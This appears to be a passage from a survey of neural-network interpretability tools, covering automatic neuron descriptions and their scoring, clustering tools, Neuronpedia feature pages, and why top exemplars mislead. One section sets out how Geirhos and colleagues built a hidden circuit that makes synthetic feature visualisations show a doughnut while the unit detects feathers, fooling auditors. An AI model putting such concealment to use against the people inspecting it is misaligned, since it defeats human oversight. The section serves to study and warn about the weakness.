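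Neurons and SAEs may also suit different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress features in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons. The list is much shorter than the neurons of all the layers put together, so it needs compression more. Compressing features everywhere, she argues, would also cause too much interference between them. If she is right, a tool needs something like an SAE to display the list between layers, but not to display neurons.

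Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, compared neurons with trained methods on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked neurons by reading what activates them and what they add to the output, without using any labelled training examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons need no extra training and don't change from one training run to the next, so they now look like a sensible default for a tool that needs labels in bulk, unless an SAE does enough better on the task at hand to justify training it.

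### Writing a description and scoring it

Whichever units a tool shows, software has to name them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues set the pattern at OpenAI in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), with GPT-4 describing neurons in the much smaller GPT-2:

1. An "explainer" model reads a neuron's exemplars, with the activation at each token rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and writes a description.
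2. A "simulator" model reads only the description and some other text, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Here is an invented example. A neuron responds to deadlines, and the explainer has proposed two descriptions:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "deadlines" | Predicted from "words about time" |
|---|---|---|---|
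| Essays | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| due | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| next | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Friday | 8 | 5 | 7 |

To calculate the correlation, subtract each column's average from its entries. The real activations average 4, which leaves −4, −4, 6, −2 and 4. The predictions from "deadlines" average 3, which leaves −1, −3, 5, −3 and 2. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives 60. The squares of the two lists add up to 88 and 48, so the score is:

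60 ÷ √(88 × 48) ≈ 0.92

The same calculation for "words about time" gives 0.59, mainly because the simulator predicted a strong response to "next". A perfect prediction would score 1, and an unrelated one about 0. The score depends only on how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real activations, so halving every prediction would not change it.

Choi and colleagues wanted to make the procedure good and efficient enough to use on a whole model. They drew exemplars from a million recorded chats and a large sample of web text. They marked the tokens with high activations instead of giving the explainer a number for every token, because it worked poorly with the numbers. They also had it write many candidate descriptions of each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one.

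One neuron in Llama's last layer shows why it helps to generate several candidate descriptions. Its exemplars include a stock-market notice in capitals, a Russian sentence about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian remark about dark matter. Of the five candidates, one about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, and another about mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08. The highest-scoring candidate, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ". The neuron responds to spelling, but a single attempt could easily have produced a plausible label about the subject matter.

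Scoring so many candidates with a large simulator would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama to predict the activations directly. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, so that it would write better candidates. For every neuron in the model, they generated 25 descriptions with this new explainer and kept the best. The cost came to about $0.046 a neuron, or some $21,000 for all 458,752. They also found that the score rises predictably with the number of candidates, so a developer can estimate in advance how much further spending would improve it.

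On a sample of neurons that the researchers also described by hand, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. It is fairer to call the two about equally good, because the comparison favours the software. Each automatic description had been chosen from 25 candidates because it scored highest on this kind of measure. The simulator had also learned its task from descriptions written by a language model, so it may have worked less well with human phrasing.

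A score of 0.61 also leaves plenty of room for error, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The test is lenient, too. For each neuron, it used the 20 passages with the strongest activations and 5 random ones. The random passages penalise descriptions that are too broad, but very little of the test covers text that activates the neuron moderately, or text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron.

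### What a description leaves out

A description is precise if the neuron responds to most of the text that fits it. Exemplars alone can't establish this, because a neuron's top exemplars may all be Bible verses even though it ignores nine out of ten Bible verses. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and found high error rates even among the highest-scoring ones. Those descriptions came from the oldest version of the method, and later ones are probably better. But Choi and colleagues still named low precision as a common fault of automatic descriptions when they began their own work.

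Exemplars are very different from ordinary activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Three tokens in 100 lie above the 97th percentile, whereas exemplars are a few dozen passages chosen from a corpus of billions of tokens. An activation can therefore be strong enough to affect the answer and still be nothing like the ones the explainer saw. This would explain the mismatch that Choi and colleagues noticed between neurons' descriptions and the texts in which those neurons have high attribution.

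Most descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, and leave out what the neuron does to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the list that the layers pass along, and this makes some next tokens more likely and others less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model inside Monitor. One neuron makes "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it has a single, simple effect on the output.

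Transluce's description of that neuron doesn't mention John. A Monitor user who wanted to know why Llama wrote "John" could overlook this neuron even with it on the screen. Typing "John" into the steering box probably wouldn't select it either, since Monitor chooses which neurons to change by searching the descriptions.

Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and examined what they contribute, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. So some of the apparent disorder among neurons may come from describing what activates them instead of what they contribute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had already proposed describing a feature by the tokens it makes more likely, and they got the best results by combining this with the usual description of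 what activates it. Estimating a feature's effect on the next token takes far less computation than searching billions of tokens for examples that activate it.

AI agents can go further by running experiments before settling on a description. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Agents wrote the descriptions, and the researchers tested them in several ways.

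In the simplest test, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That test is easy, because if the label is "Colorado", for example, almost any random passage can be ruled out. A passage about Utah would be a better test of whether the label is precise.

Another test connects the description to the model's behaviour. The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. Suppose ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.08 of this. Recovering 0.058 would then give a score of about 73%, the figure Tigges and colleagues report for strong activations. This score is more informative than a correlation because errors in the predicted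 activations count only as far as they affect the model's predictions. But without results from both methods on the same neurons, we cannot say how much better the agents' descriptions are than those in Monitor.

Using the agents' descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarised the exemplars would be unlikely to make this possible, so the result is good evidence that the agents had identified what the neurons respond to most. Neither this result nor the 73% for simulation shows users what a moderate activation means, because both are based on the neurons' strongest activations.

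## How can a user trace a summary back to neurons and examples?

Some automatic descriptions are wrong, and users can catch the mistakes only if the tool provides provenance, the chain from a summary back to its evidence. The user can check something different at each link:

| What the user sees | What it rests on | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster title | Neurons | Does every neuron belong here? |
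| Neuron's description | Exemplars | Does the description fit all of them, including the weaker ones? |
| Exemplar | Source text or image, with activations | Which word or part of the image activates the neuron? |

Passing one check doesn't guarantee the next. Ten neurons described as "dogs" make a tidy cluster even if half of the descriptions are wrong.

### Grouping neurons by the images they share

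*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) links summaries to neurons and examples, starting from the examples. It covers InceptionV1, an image classifier that some of the same researchers had already mapped in Summit, and groups neurons before anyone has named them.

For each neuron, the software finds the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that activate it most. It compares two neurons by the Jaccard similarity of their lists:

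similarity = images on both lists ÷ images on at least one list

Two neurons that share 36 images have 364 distinct images in total, so their similarity is about 0.1. This is far more overlap than chance would produce, since two random lists of this length would share 0.03 images on average.

Comparing every pair of neurons would take too long in a large network such as the Llama model in Monitor, which has about 105 billion pairs. Park and colleagues avoid comparing every pair by using two standard techniques.

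The first is min-hashing, which shuffles all the images and records which of each neuron's 200 images comes first in the new order. Two neurons' records match exactly when the earliest image on either list is on both lists. Every image on the two lists is equally likely to be the earliest, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. If one neuron's list were images 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another's were 3, 4, 5 and 6, the records would match in two cases out of six.

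The second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, uses 6,000 of these records for each neuron, divided into 2,000 bands of three. If two neurons have the same three records in a band, they go into the same "bucket", and one shared bucket is enough to group them. The software sorts neurons into buckets instead of comparing every pair, so the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

For two neurons with similarity s, the probability of sharing at least one bucket is:

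1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Here r, the number of records in a band, is 3, and b, the number of bands, is 2,000. With a similarity of 0.1, all three records in a band match with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. The probability that no band matches is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14, so the neurons share a bucket about 86% of the time.

| Images in common | Similarity | Chance of sharing a bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 3% |
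| 19 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 36 | 0.1 | 86% |
| 67 | 0.2 | almost 100% |

These settings rarely miss neurons with a large overlap, but they also group neurons that merely respond to the same scenes. Cars and roads often appear in the same photographs, so a car neuron and a road neuron may share many images.

A second pass separates them by comparing where in the image each neuron responds. Neurons in this kind of network produce an activation map, a grid with one activation for each position in the image. The software recalculates the Jaccard similarity using the positions where each neuron's activation is above zero. Suppose a car neuron is active at 10 positions and a road neuron at 12, with 2 in common. Their similarity is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. Two dog-face neurons that are each active at 10 positions, with 9 in common, have a similarity of 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82.

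This pass uses 20 bands of 15 records, so a match on any one image requires a large overlap. But the software tries up to 100 images for each group, and a match on one of them is enough. Two maps with a similarity of 0.6 on every image would match on a given image about 1% of the time, but on at least one of 100 images about 61% of the time. Some neurons may therefore be in a cluster because of one or two images, which is a good reason to let users inspect the cluster's members.

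### From a map to a photograph

NeuroCartography also shows which concepts tend to occur together. For each image, the software lists the neurons that have it in their top 200, shuffles the list and pairs up neighbours. It then gives each neuron a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusts the vectors to reduce this quantity for each pair:

−log σ(a · b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The product a · b is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The quantity to be minimized is 0.13 when the product is 2 and 2.13 when it is −2, so training pulls paired neurons together. It also pushes them away from randomly chosen neurons, since otherwise every neuron could end up in the same place. The UMAP algorithm then flattens the vectors into a two-dimensional map.

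The map appears beside a graph of the clusters that matter most for a chosen class. Selecting a cluster highlights its neurons on the map and shows image patches for them, and pointing at a neuron on the map highlights its cluster. Park and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user, Sarah, who is studying how InceptionV1 recognises Maltese dogs. She opens a cluster for dog faces and sees that one of its neurons lies far from the others on the map. Its nearest neighbours respond to furry bodies and furry heads, so it does seem to belong with dogs. Sarah can check this herself by looking at the image patches available at each step.

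In the same way, the researchers noticed a few neurons far from all the rest, opened their patches and found watermarks. A watermark can appear on a photograph of anything, so these neurons often share images with one another but not with neurons for any particular object. Watermarks are an obvious candidate for a spurious cue, but the map doesn't show whether InceptionV1 relies on them.

### Would other people see the same groups?

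Park and colleagues tested their clusters with 244 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed patches for six neurons. In most questions, five came from one cluster and the sixth came from elsewhere in the network. In the rest, all six were chosen at random. The workers selected the neurons that belonged together, if any did, and named the group. They made 3,374 judgments.

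| Source of the group | How often workers included an intruder | Separation of members from intruders | Similarity of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Random neurons | 30.6% | – | – |

A separation of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how similar in meaning different workers' names for the same group were, as measured by a model. Names for different groups had an average similarity of 0.30.

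The clusters are clearly coherent to people, though workers accepted intruders about twice as often as they did with groups chosen by hand. The test is fairly easy, because a neuron drawn at random from the whole network is unlikely to resemble the others. A road neuron in a cluster of car neurons would have been harder to spot, and is the kind of mistake the method is most likely to make. The result for random neurons suggests that people readily see a pattern where there is none, which matters for any tool that shows exemplars.

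### When descriptions decide the groups

In NeuroCartography, people name the clusters after the software has formed them, so a bad name doesn't change which neurons are in a cluster. Monitor instead groups neurons whose descriptions have similar wording, so a wrong description puts a neuron in the wrong cluster.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, show that features with the same label can behave differently. They examined SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B that have automatic labels on Neuronpedia. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, were all labelled "references to coffee", so any method that compares labels would put them together. Yet they responded differently to the same passage about coffee, and steering them had different effects. The layer 29 feature responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin".

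Suppose all three features were active while a model wrote about a funeral café. A cluster titled "coffee" would appear to have three pieces of evidence, although one feature might be active only because the text mentions a coffin. The model that writes the title can't detect this from the labels alone. A user who typed "coffee" to weaken the concept would also change how the original model writes about coffins.

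Differences in label wording can be just as misleading. Layer 18 has five features with slightly different labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to match each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The intended feature had the strongest response for only two of the five lists.

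Clustering by activity avoids these errors, but it requires running the network over a large dataset first, which took Park and colleagues two runs of about five hours each on a machine with eight graphics processors. The clusters also depend on what the dataset contains. Descriptions are easier to reuse, because software can regroup them for each new conversation. A tool could use both by grouping neurons according to their descriptions and then warning the user when their activations don't fit the grouping.

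### Neurons that belong to several groups

NeuroCartography can't divide up a polysemantic neuron. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the tool has to treat it as a single unit. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, group the meanings instead, so one neuron can appear in several groups. Their method explains one class at a time:

1. The software starts with the output neuron for a class, such as "bee", and finds the 16 neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to it. It repeats this for each of those neurons, layer by layer.
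2. For each chosen neuron, it collects the 50 image patches that activate it most and divides them into sets of similar patches. It judges similarity by how the network responds to the patches.
3. It merges similar sets from different neurons. A neuron joins a group for each of its sets, so one that responds to both petals and wings could join two groups.
4. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that accepts images, describes what the patches in each group have in common.

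A polysemantic neuron can respond to any of several concepts, so its activation alone doesn't reveal which one is in the image. Cao and colleagues therefore score a group of neurons by dividing each neuron's activation by its maximum and taking the geometric mean of the results. With three neurons at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of their maximum, the score is about 0.80. If the third falls to 0.01, the score drops to about 0.19. A high score requires every neuron in the group to respond, which is unlikely unless the concept they share is present.

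Cao and colleagues used these scores to find out why ResNet50, another image classifier, mistakes other things for bees. In 2024, Kim and colleagues had used captions of the images to suggest that the model associates bees with flower petals. NeurFlow found one group of neurons for pink petals and another for green backgrounds, and most of the mistaken images scored highly on both. When Cao and colleagues turned off the neurons in these groups, the model stopped predicting "bee", while turning off random neurons changed very little.

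They also checked each group's name by turning off the group and finding the images whose "bee" score fell most. The images did contain petals or green backgrounds. This check is a useful addition because it shows the user images whose score depends on the group, as well as images that activate it.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the petals, though, because a neuron in the petal group may also belong to the bee group, and turning it off removes both meanings. NeurFlow can also miss meanings because it takes its patches from images of a single class. For example, the neuron for cats and cars would not show either meaning in pictures of bees.

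### What a feature page shows

Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page, so a user can check a label without writing code. It also covers 8.6 million ordinary neurons from ten models, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*. A typical page, like the one in the guide Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, contains:

- **Top activations:** the exemplars, with the active tokens marked.
- **Affected output words:** the tokens that the feature makes most and least likely. EleutherAI, a research group, calculates these by multiplying the feature's direction by the table of weights that turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for each token.
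- **Activation density:** the percentage of tokens on which the feature is active.
- **A live test:** a box where the user can type any text and see whether the feature responds.
- **A permanent link:** an address made up of the model, the SAE and the feature's number.

The page names the dataset that the examples come from and the model that generated the label. Users can vote on labels, propose their own and leave comments.

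Neuronpedia labels feature 993 in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B as concerning discussions of "explanation". The feature has a density of 0.025%, or one token in 4,000, which is plausible for a specific concept. Three of the ten output words it promotes most are versions of "why", and most of the others are fragments such as "abel" and "umont". The feature might therefore respond to explanations in general or only to questions that ask for one. A user could check by typing "The explanation is simple" and "Why did she leave?" into the test box.

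The output words are weaker evidence for this feature than for one near the end of the model. The calculation covers only a feature's direct effect on the output, and the 29 layers after layer 2 can use or change what a feature there contributes.

### Rejecting a label

A user can spot some bad labels by checking the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled as mentions of climate change that was active on 96.67% of tokens. Almost no text mentions climate change that often, so the label must be wrong or badly incomplete. At the other extreme, Neuronpedia has a GPT-2 feature with a density of 0.000%. Instead of a label, it has a note generated by the labelling model that the neuron did not activate on any of the examples.

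Other automatic labels look doubtful when compared with a single example. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page, which lists recent labels, shows "study what" next to the name of an Italian restaurant. Another label is several hundred words of the labelling model's unfinished reasoning.

Reading past the first few exemplars also helps. *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* (2026), a blog post, describes a feature with a label about Redbubble, a website for selling printed goods. The top three exemplars fit the label, but the fourth seems to come from a honey seller's website, the seventh is a note about a software bug, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit.

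A user may also need to look at what follows the active token. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, describes a feature of one of Google's Gemma models that an automatic method had labelled "citation numbers". In every exemplar, the token after the most active one was "8", so a better label was "say 8". The list of output words would not have revealed this, because it had nothing to do with the number. The output words were decisive for another feature, because they were all cities, while the old label was a mixture of places, politics and code.

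A user can test the "coffee" label on a feature in layer 29 by typing "coffee shop" and "coffin". The feature responds to both, which contradicts the label. Ronge and colleagues also tested it by steering. They gave Llama the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, and it normally went on to write about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, Llama avoided the word "coffin" but still wrote about the object, using other words such as "casket". The feature therefore has more to do with the spelling than with coffins or coffee.

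A live test can also support a label. To test a different coffee feature, in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from one about quantum physics to one about a cappuccino. The feature's activation rose with each level, as expected from its label. This is a better test than typing "coffee" alone because it includes related text that should activate the feature only weakly.

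Ronge and colleagues' examples show that a user can often expose a bad label in a minute or two, if the user has a reason to doubt it. The examples don't show how often labels fail, because Ronge and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular problems.

### Finding features without relying on labels

A user who searches Neuronpedia by label may find the "coff" feature when searching for "coffee" but miss it when searching for "coffin". *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes two kinds of search that don't rely on labels. The user can enter some text and see which features respond most strongly to it, either over the whole text or token by token. The token-by-token search has a density filter that can hide features that are active almost everywhere.

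Lin used this search to look for a feature that responds to words beginning with z. He entered several such words, raised the density limit to include fairly general features, and found a candidate. He then tested it on 427 words beginning with z from a Scrabble list, and it responded to all of them.

That is good evidence that the feature doesn't miss many z words, a common failure in SAEs. It doesn't show that the feature stays inactive on other words, since a feature that activated on every word would pass the same test. A user would also have to try words such as "apple" and "xylophone" before accepting "starts with z" as the label.

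Neuronpedia saves searches and steering results at permanent links, so a colleague who opens a link sees the same output. It doesn't save one-off activation tests. If a user disproves a label with a test sentence but doesn't put that sentence in a comment, the next visitor may see only the wrong label.

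## Can examples of what activates a neuron be trusted?

The examples on a feature's page are real texts with real activations, but the software selects them in a misleading way. If a neuron is active on a million tokens of a corpus and the page shows the top 20, the user sees one in 50,000 of the activations, and only the strongest ones.

Suppose also that the strongest 1% of these activations occur in Bible verses and the other 99% in lists of numbers. All 20 exemplars will be Bible verses, and "Bible verses" will look like a perfect label. If the page instead showed 20 activations chosen at random, there would be an 82% chance that none came from the Bible.

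Real neurons can divide their range in a similar way. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. Changing only the range for one concept damaged the model's other abilities less than turning off the whole neuron did.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that knowing which images activate a unit least and most guarantees almost nothing about its response to other images. If a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1, and a user knows which image produces each extreme, the user can guess 0.5 for every new image and never be wrong by more than 0.5. No other rule has a better guarantee, because for any network there is another with the same two extreme images and very different values in between. This is a worst-case result, and a network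 trained on photographs may behave much more predictably, so researchers have to test how much exemplars help in practice.

### The same neuron in different datasets

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treated each of these numbers as a neuron. They looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four datasets. They give neuron 221's top sentences for three of the datasets, and it seemed to have a clear meaning in each:

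| Dataset | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

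They also tried random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for a concept, yet 82% of the top sentences for these directions had a pattern. A coherent set of examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit stands for a concept.

The likely explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours, so they have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours and the pattern change with the dataset. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since one found 40 patterns in 25 sets and another found only 23 patterns in 40 sets.

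Some associations between neurons and words held up across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from the weakest fifth of a neuron's activations to the strongest. In any single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets, but most of the trends a user could see in one dataset would not appear in all the others.

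The illusion may be weaker in tools such as Monitor. BERT's 768 numbers are the output of its last layer, which Linsefors would expect to be more compressed than the neurons Monitor shows. Those numbers also summarised a whole sentence, whereas Monitor records activations for each token.

SAE features have a related problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored descriptions of the same features in two language models, using examples from four corpora and several random draws from one corpus. Average scores were fairly stable, but the features' rankings changed. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. A difference between corpora might mean that a feature is specialised, but a difference between draws from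 the same corpus is noise. Each corpus had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so tools that search much more text may get steadier results.

### Predicting a response from images

If examples explain what activates a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to a new input. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on units of the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

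The example images were either photographs or synthetic. Software makes a synthetic image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Synthetic images are appealing because they might isolate what the unit detects. Photographs that activate a feather unit usually show whole birds, so a user can't easily rule out that the unit detects beaks or blue sky.

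In practice, the photographs worked better:

| Experiment | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 participants, several examples per unit | 92% | 82% |
| 23 participants, one example per unit | 73% | 65% |

Without any examples, participants scored close to 50%, and experts did no better than lay people. Scores dropped when participants saw only a single example, which is a good reason for a tool to show several, including some that barely activate the unit.

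This was an easy test, because the new photographs were also among those in the dataset that activated the unit most strongly or most weakly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a larger version with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine image models (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023). When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, and newer and larger models were no easier to predict.

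The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models. They kept the most extreme images as examples but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance.

An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do, so the response is not weak. If image models are like the language model that Tigges and colleagues studied, people stop being able to tell what activates a unit while it is still active enough to affect the output. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, though, because photographs with less extreme activations would be harder to tell apart even for someone who knew exactly what the unit detects.

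### Images made to mislead

Someone who controls the model can also decide what its synthetic images show. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. It uses a unit D that responds to doughnuts, a unit F that responds to feathers, and a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With k as a large constant, the circuit amounts to:

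B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Let k be 100. For a photograph of a feather with D = 0 and F = 8, B is 0 and C is 8, so the new unit A has an activation of 8, the same as the feather unit. When software generates a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The software therefore produces a picture of a doughnut for a unit that acts as a feather detector on every real photograph.

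The researchers did this to the whole last layer, and the model's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the units' synthetic images show the Mona Lisa. An auditor therefore can't rely on synthetic images if the company that supplied the model has something to hide. Photographs are safer, but Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

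Synthetic images can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the model. Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic images for InceptionV1's classes and compared the activations they caused with those caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations from synthetic images of a class resembled those from photographs of that class about as little as the activations from unrelated photographs did. The similarity rose only in the last third. They recommend using synthetic images to find ideas but not to confirm them.

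Researchers can now generate text examples as well. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a trained model to write texts for any chosen direction in a language model. One test used a sentence that never mentions war, about a woman whose letters stopped coming after a telegram. All eight generated texts mentioned the war, but this result comes from a hand-picked selection of outputs. Generated text has the same weakness as synthetic images, because it shows what can activate a feature and not what usually does.

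### Sampling the whole range

The simplest remedy is to show examples from every part of the range. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether weaker activations make sense to people. They divided each feature's activations into ten bands, from weakest to strongest. The task was to pick out the one passage in a set of five that didn't activate the feature, when the other four came from the same band. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

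The two researchers answered the questions themselves for 56 features of a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest activation bands. Weaker activations were harder to interpret but far from random. Experienced researchers may do better than ordinary users, and an unrelated passage is fairly easy to spot.

In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different band. When four came from the strongest band and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. The strongest and weakest passages must therefore often look different, and a label based on the strongest may not fit the weakest.

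In the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, a model used descriptions of features to predict which examples would activate them. Of the examples it predicted would activate a feature, 85% did, but it identified only 64% of all the examples that activated the feature. The paper attributes the misses to descriptions that rely on the examples with the strongest activations.

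Sampled examples can also include activations that have little to do with meaning. Ronge and colleagues found features that respond far more to the marker at the start of a text than to any ordinary word. One feature, labelled as concerning monetary values, had an activation of 156 on that marker. The marker could take up every example on a feature's page, but leaving it out would hide the feature's strongest response from the user.

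SAEfarer, the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), places a histogram of a feature's activations next to its top example. Users can then see whether that example is typical or an outlier without reading hundreds of passages.

### Near misses

A page that shows only texts that activate a feature, however many, doesn't show which similar texts leave it inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such texts by giving a language model 15 activating examples for a feature and asking it to write ten more like them. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

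Most features of a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B did well. But of 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable by the usual score, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were a fair test, people compared some of those that failed to activate the feature with the exemplars, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable" from the exemplars, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

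The 6% failure rate probably understates the problem. The researchers excluded rare features and those that stopped responding once the exemplars were shortened, which removed about four fifths of their original sample. They also found that larger SAEs had less reliable features on average.

Conversely, a feature can respond to text that its label doesn't cover. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Step-by-step reasoning contains many words like "wait" and "let", so the features might detect those words instead of the reasoning. They took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 settings and inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each candidate into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active.

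That range includes some very small increases. In the 14 main settings, the increase was large for 23% to 66% of the candidates, so a few words can still activate many features.

For each of 248 of the remaining candidates, a language model generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contains no reasoning but should still activate the feature, such as a passage that opens with "Let's break down". The second was real reasoning, paraphrased so that it should not activate the feature. Ma and colleagues found both kinds of counterexample for every feature and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

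This standard is demanding, because the model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and few detectors of anything would pass such a test. The result is good evidence against labelling any of these features "reasoning", but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant to reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that a model might spread reasoning over many features.

A tool can run both kinds of check before it displays a label. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have a language model write some prompts that fit a description and others that fall just outside it. They combine the results as follows:

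score = 2 × hits × rejections ÷ (hits + rejections)

Hits are the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and rejections are the share of near misses that don't. Suppose a feature responds to cats. The label "animals" would score low on hits, because prompts about horses wouldn't activate the feature. The label "Siamese cats" would score low on rejections, because prompts about Persian cats would activate it. With 95% hits and 50% rejections, the overall score is 66%, lower than the ordinary average of 72.5%, so a high result on one test can't make up for a low result on the other.

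### The user's own text and the model's output

These tests still depend on prompts that someone else chose. A live test, like the one on Neuronpedia's feature pages, lets users try the kind of text they care about. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to match that label didn't activate the feature, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. A web developer could have discovered that the label was wrong by pasting in a page of ordinary instructions. Finding the right label would have been harder, because the developer would have had to think of trying text about Dart.

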